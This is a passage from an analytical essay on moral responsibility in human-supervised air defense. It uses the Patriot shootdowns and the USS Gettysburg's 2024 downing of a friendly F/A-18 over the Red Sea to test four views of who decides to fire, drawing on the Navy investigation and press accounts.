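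Davidovic also questions how much control an approval gives people. Engineers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators keep rejecting good recommendations, the engineers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. These changes make the combined system more accurate but gradually reduce the operator's influence on the result.

Davidovic sees no moral difference between choosing one target and describing which targets to hit within a set area, if the information is equally good. On this view, a commander who sets an Aegis ship to fire at anything fast, low and inbound acts no worse than an officer who picks out the same missiles one at a time.

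Someone who wants humans to decide can still accept much of this argument for sea-skimming missiles. Hardly anything friendly flies like one, so a person who reviews each shot will catch few mistakes and may let an attacker through. But the argument depends on the mix of targets, and a setting that suits one mix can be disastrous for another. The Army learned this when it took a mode designed to intercept nuclear missiles in space and used it where friendly fighters were also flying.

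The condition about equally good information is also harder to meet for aircraft. A description written in advance can unintentionally cover an airliner, as in the imaginary carrier group, while an officer watching the track may notice that something doesn't fit. The engineers could test operators on wrong recommendations as well as right ones, and adjust the display until operators reject the wrong ones more often. After 2003 the Army began training crews to question Patriot's identifications, though Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

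An unused veto is not a decision to fire, even if it is sometimes right to fire without a decision about each target. Hawley complains that officials have claimed "positive human control" when they had little more than someone sitting at the console. It would be more honest to call a shot that nobody vetoed automatic, and to treat switching on the automatic mode as the human decision. Whoever makes that decision can take minutes or hours over it and can limit the mode to certain targets, areas and periods. But that person also has to notice when friendly aircraft enter the area and switch the mode off. In 2003, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode after the Tornado shootdown, even though they no longer trusted it to fire without a second look.

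## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 as a test of the four views

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, twenty-one years after the Patriot shootdowns, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles over the Red Sea at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to their own carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected in time, and the second narrowly missed another. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Everyone survived, so investigators could hear from both the aircrews and the sailors in the combat information center (CIC).

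The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded another carrier group, oversaw it. The report is 152 pages long, according to Air Force Times. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) describes it as the most heavily redacted of the four reports the Navy published that day on accidents during the deployment of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Journalists who read the report quote different passages and disagree on a few details.

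### Seven days out of 45

The Gettysburg was the air defense ship for the Truman's group, so its crew watched for air threats to all the ships in it. The cruiser was the first of its class to go through a deep modernization that upgraded its air defense systems, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission*.

The Gettysburg's crew had little practice with the carrier, though. The cruiser operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy also cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days because the East Coast was short of ships that refuel others at sea. A strike group official told investigators that this left no time to find out what didn't work and try something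 else.

The cruiser reached the Red Sea on 18 December. Air Force Times reports that the carrier arrived ten days before the shootdown, while Business Insider reports that the group entered seven days before. Seven days fits better, because Air Force Times also reports that the cruiser arrived four days after the carrier.

On 21 December the carrier launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg's crew had not helped to plan them. The air wing had prepared an air defense brief for that night, but the group's air and missile defense commander had not fully approved it, and some units never received it. Members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand when the strike would happen, how the jets would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

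A plan for returning jets usually sets their routes, heights and times. A crew that knows the plan can recognize a friendly jet by where it is flying, even if its IFF reply doesn't come through. The Gettysburg's watch team had largely lost this check before the first jet took off.

### The night of the shootdown

Air Force Times appears to give all its times in Greenwich time, which militaries call Zulu. Greenwich time is three hours behind Yemen, so some accounts date the shootdown to 21 December.

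| Zulu time, 21 December | Time in Yemen | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | About 8 p.m. | The carrier launches its strikes |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | About 9 p.m. to just after midnight | The Link 16 data link is down |
| 11:25 p.m. | 2:25 a.m. | The Gettysburg fires at the first jet |
| 11:26 p.m. | 2:26 a.m. | The Gettysburg fires at the second jet |
| Almost 11:30 p.m. | Almost 2:30 a.m. | The admiral's battle watch captain has still not ordered the cruiser to stop |

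The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the Americans expected, so commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the group. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that the change "surprised" him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the group then spent several hours fending off anti-ship cruise missiles and attack drones.

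As the jets headed back to the carrier, a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's CIC. The cruiser's helicopter was landing, and the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because its beam can harm a helicopter. They restored it only shortly before the engagements. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar, and the cruiser's IFF system was malfunctioning. Some people seemed unsure whether the Houthi attack was over. Some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025).

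People aboard the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two Super Hornets then appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The first jet was a tanker that had been refueling other fighters. Its crew saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned toward them. "Are you seeing this?" the pilot asked the weapons officer, and they ejected. The pilot heard the missile explode after his parachute opened.

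The Gettysburg fired again 92 seconds after the first launch, according to WHRO. The second jet had refueled from the first shortly before and was coming in to land. Its crew saw the explosion and then a missile turning toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and both men prepared to eject but stayed in the jet when they saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and exploded in the water. A Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, so this is consistent with The Aviationist's figure of 100 feet.

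The group's lawyer was the first person on the admiral's staff to notice something wrong. At 11:25 the lawyer saw blue tracks, the color for friendly, on what the staff had believed was an enemy cruise missile. A voice on a radio circuit then said, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who was watching the fight for the admiral, gave no order to stop. The investigators list several orders this officer could have given, including "cease fire" and "hold fire". In American air defense, "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also tells the crew to stop them if it can.

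### Why the jets appeared as unknown

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the report on several recurring IFF faults that the watchstanders described. One was "stale IFF video", presumably old replies that stayed on the screen after the aircraft had moved on. Another was missing replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that only friendly military equipment can answer. A third was "IFF not correlating with CEC". When that happens, CEC may have an accurate composite track of a jet, and the ship may have received the jet's friendly reply, but the computer doesn't connect the two, so an operator sees an accurately placed aircraft that seems not to be replying.

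Link 16 should have helped, because a fighter on the link regularly broadcasts its identity and precise position. The three-hour outage had ended more than two hours before the cruiser fired, so it can't by itself explain the missing labels. But the link had worked badly aboard the Gettysburg for weeks, and the investigators list these broadcasts among the ship's equipment problems.

The new watch didn't know that the IFF system was faulty. The investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten objects are approaching the group, one a missile and nine friendly jets. If the IFF system displays 95 percent of friendly replies, then on average 0.45 jets look silent, and a silent object has about a 69 percent chance of being the missile (1 ÷ 1.45). If a fault hides half of the replies, 4.5 jets look silent and the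 chance drops to about 18 percent (1 ÷ 5.5), but an officer who doesn't know about the fault will still put it at 69 percent.

The same fault could also have made the crew more confident that every jet had landed. When IFF and Link 16 are working, a screen with no friendly symbols near the carrier means that no friendly aircraft are in the air, but when they aren't working, the screen looks the same even with several jets still waiting to land.

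### Whether the missiles flew on another unit's data

No public account shows that the Gettysburg used another unit's radar to guide either missile. The first jet's crew could see the cruiser when it fired, so the jet was above the cruiser's horizon. The cruiser had also restored its radar coverage by then, so it probably tracked both jets itself. Its crew seems to have known where the jets were but misidentified them. The case therefore tests how ships share identifications, and only indirectly tests engage on remote.

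Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, published a more detailed account, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, on Station HYPO in early 2025. He wrote it before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources. According to Eyer, CEC was down that night, and the crew knew this but had not reported it. The watchstanders' complaint about intermittent faults in IFF and CEC implies that the network was running for at least part of the deployment, but Eyer may still be right about that night. TWZ also quotes the investigators as listing "CDEC" among the ship's deficient equipment, which may be a slip for CEC.

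A working CEC could have made the mistake less likely. Eyer thinks it would have removed any chance of it, but that is too strong because the network also depends on IFF to identify friends. By Eyer's account, one of the cruiser's operators received a friendly reply from the jet before the crew reduced the radar's coverage for the helicopter. When the radar picked up the jet again, someone labeled it an incoming missile. Measurements from other ships might have maintained the track and its friendly label in between.

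Eyer also says that the cruiser's missile system automatically challenges a target by IFF before every launch and will not fire if it gets a valid Mode 5 reply. But the reply has to pass through a program called Command and Decision, which he says sometimes got stuck on Mode 5 messages, position messages from Link 16, and reports from the operators who listen for radar signals. One of those operators had recognized the jet by its radar but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report went no further. If he is right, three apparently separate ways of recognizing a friend depended on one program. The Navy has confirmed problems with IFF software and with the position messages, but not the rest of this account.

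### Findings, penalties and repairs

The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* and three other outlets quote this wording. Only TWZ has "responsible" instead of "reasonable", which is probably a copying error. The investigators judged the decision wrong given the "totality of information available" to the captain, and added that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

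U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up persistently when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The summary doesn't mention the captain's decision or the IFF faults.

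Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, also criticized himself. "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group, he wrote, given the state of its equipment and the skill of its crews. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged a more questioning attitude and better support for the group.

The Navy has not published any penalties. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025, a term the service uses for both dismissals and routine changes of command. The Washington Times (2025) writes that Hodges had served a standard two-year tour. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action against the operators involved but felt no obligation to publish the results. No names or punishments appear to have come out since. The cruiser has gone back to sea, on missions described in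 the U.S. Navy's *USS Gettysburg Returns to Naval Station Norfolk from U.S. Southern Command Missions*.

After the shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and started 15 training initiatives. An officer at the press briefing said that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers. More than 30 American surface ships had fought in the region by then, and presumably some of them had the same fault without shooting down a friendly jet. This suggests that the fault alone was not enough to cause the shootdown. But most of those ships may never have had a carrier's jets flying home past them during an attack.

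### What the captain decided

The verdict that Hodges was imprudent makes sense only if he decided something, since a malfunction can't be imprudent. He meant to fire but, like the captain of the Vincennes, was wrong about what he was firing at. The view that the firing ship's captain decides therefore fits this case better than it fits the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18.

"Totality of information available" is a demanding standard because it includes what Hodges could have learned by asking, and perhaps also what his operators knew but had not told him. He had at least one reason to ask who was still in the air. He had called his superiors about strike jets taking on defensive duties, so he might have expected some of them to return later than planned.

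It is still hard to tell how careless the captain was. None of the press accounts gives the time of that call, how long he had between hearing about each track and firing, or who first called the tracks missiles. Hawley's complaint about hindsight in the Patriot case could also apply here, because the Navy's investigators knew how the night had ended. But they acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond the captain's control, had constrained him.

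This view explains who gave the order and who has to answer for it, but not why Hodges, an experienced officer, mistook a returning tanker for a cruise missile. The investigators attribute the mistake to both Hodges, who had "low situational awareness", and his team, which "was unable to help him regain it".

The Gettysburg's captain also had one fewer check than most captains. An ordinary destroyer's captain answers to an air defense commander on another ship, who may have a better picture of the airspace and can tell the destroyer to hold fire. In this group, the air defense commander was aboard the Gettysburg itself. According to Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation who spoke to Task & Purpose, the ship's watchstanders manned the air defense stations for both the ship and the group. Only the admiral and his staff were in a position to overrule them.

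### Five minutes without an order

The investigators found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stepped in to stop the second shot. Martin explained that superiors give their subordinates some leeway but have a duty to override an order that could be wrong or dangerous.

Under command by negation, the staff's silence formally counted as consent to both launches. But nothing in the public accounts suggests that the battle watch captain had considered the tracks and agreed with the cruiser's crew, so the silence is evidence that the staff failed to act, not that it decided to shoot.

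The delay of almost five minutes probably mattered less than it seems. The two launches came 92 seconds apart, and the staff had no clear warning before the first. A quick order to cease fire could have prevented only the second, and only if someone had recognized the mistake, told the battle watch captain and reached the cruiser in that time. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, so even a prompt order might not have got through. The delay would have mattered more if the cruiser had kept firing.

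### What earlier decisions explain

Most of the causes the investigators found date from before the strikes. The group's exercise was shortened, the cruiser was sent away from the carrier for weeks, and the strike's planners left out the cruiser's crew. Maintainers and commanders tolerated IFF faults that everyone could have known about. The case supports the view that many people decide beforehand well, if that view means that such people largely determine the outcome. Wikoff's admission comes close to a senior officer's endorsement of it.

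But the officials who cut the exercise did not decide to fire, though they may deserve blame for taking a risk with the group. They were dealing with a shortage of refueling ships and, unlike the staff officer who drew the airway in the imaginary carrier group, were not choosing targets, even in general terms. Their choice contributed to the shootdown more as the headwind would have in that example, although the effects of poor training are foreseeable.

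A decision about when ships may fire would be a better candidate. Eyer, writing for Station HYPO, says that the group was under an air warning that required its ships to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly". This is close to "weapons free". Under "weapons tight", ships could not have fired on a track marked "unknown". If Eyer is right, whoever set the looser rule had already decided that ships could fire on a track because it lacked a friendly label, and the IFF fault then removed that label from friendly jets.

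Even so, the rule may not have determined what happened. The watch team believed it was looking at cruise missiles heading for the group, and a captain may fire at those in self-defense under any setting.

### Whether anyone could have checked the tracks

The view that nobody really decides applies best when an officer has no way to find out that a track is wrong. It applies less well to the Gettysburg's shootdown of a friendly fighter returning to its carrier, because investigators found that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly.

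Some of that information was aboard the carrier, where the Super Hornets were coming in to land and people should have been expecting them. Eyer reports that at least one person on the carrier announced over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. The cruiser's crew might have prevented the shootdown by asking the carrier which aircraft were still in the air.

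Identifying the aircraft as a missile may have kept the team from making the most useful check, which was to radio it. A crew can call an unknown aircraft, as the Vincennes did, but a crew that thinks it sees a cruise missile has nobody to call. A Navy helicopter commander who saw the first shot told investigators that there was no warning before it.

Hew held that commanders are moral agents only if they have some way to confirm that their sensors work. The Gettysburg's crew had one, since other people aboard knew that the IFF system kept failing, but that knowledge didn't reach the people who took over the watch. The investigators held that Hodges had "the ability to have understood and mitigated" both the faulty equipment and the poor training of his watchstanders, which in Hew's terms makes him responsible for his ignorance.

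The view fits the operators who had just come on watch better. They saw a silent track on a system they had every reason to think was working, and the screen showed no sign of a fault. Some of them may have done little more than pass on a symbol. The investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, which is automation bias. But it is hard to blame operators for trusting a system when colleagues who knew it was faulty had not told them.

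### Whether the team decided

The view that the team and its equipment decide together explains the mistake most fully. Someone aboard knew about the IFF fault, the carrier's staff knew which jets were still flying, the group's lawyer saw friendly tracks, and Hodges had the authority to fire. Together they knew enough to identify the aircraft, but Hodges gave the order without all of that information. Something similar happened in 1988, when the captain of the Sides judged that Flight 655 was not a threat and the captain of the Vincennes fired at it.

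The Navy's findings rely on this view more than their verdict on Hodges suggests. The investigators faulted the crew for a lack of forceful backup, which treats catching a superior's error as part of everyone's job in the room. If the information "available" to Hodges included what his operators knew, the investigators also judged him by the whole team's knowledge.

It's less clear that there was a single team. The sailors Hutchins studied corrected each other's errors because they worked side by side and had done each other's jobs. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart, and on the night of the shootdown they gave aircrews conflicting information. The investigators criticized a lack of cohesion, which implies that the group had not become a team in the sense this view requires. Saying that the group decided to fire on its own jets would also hide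 that some members knew better, which matters when the problem of many hands already makes blame hard to assign.

WHRO reports that the third jet escaped because someone aboard the Gettysburg yelled "abort". None of the accounts identifies this person or explains what they had noticed. The shout came from one person, who had apparently concluded that the ship should not fire. That makes it harder to describe the shout as the team finally correcting itself, as a navigation team does when a sailor overhears a wrong bearing.
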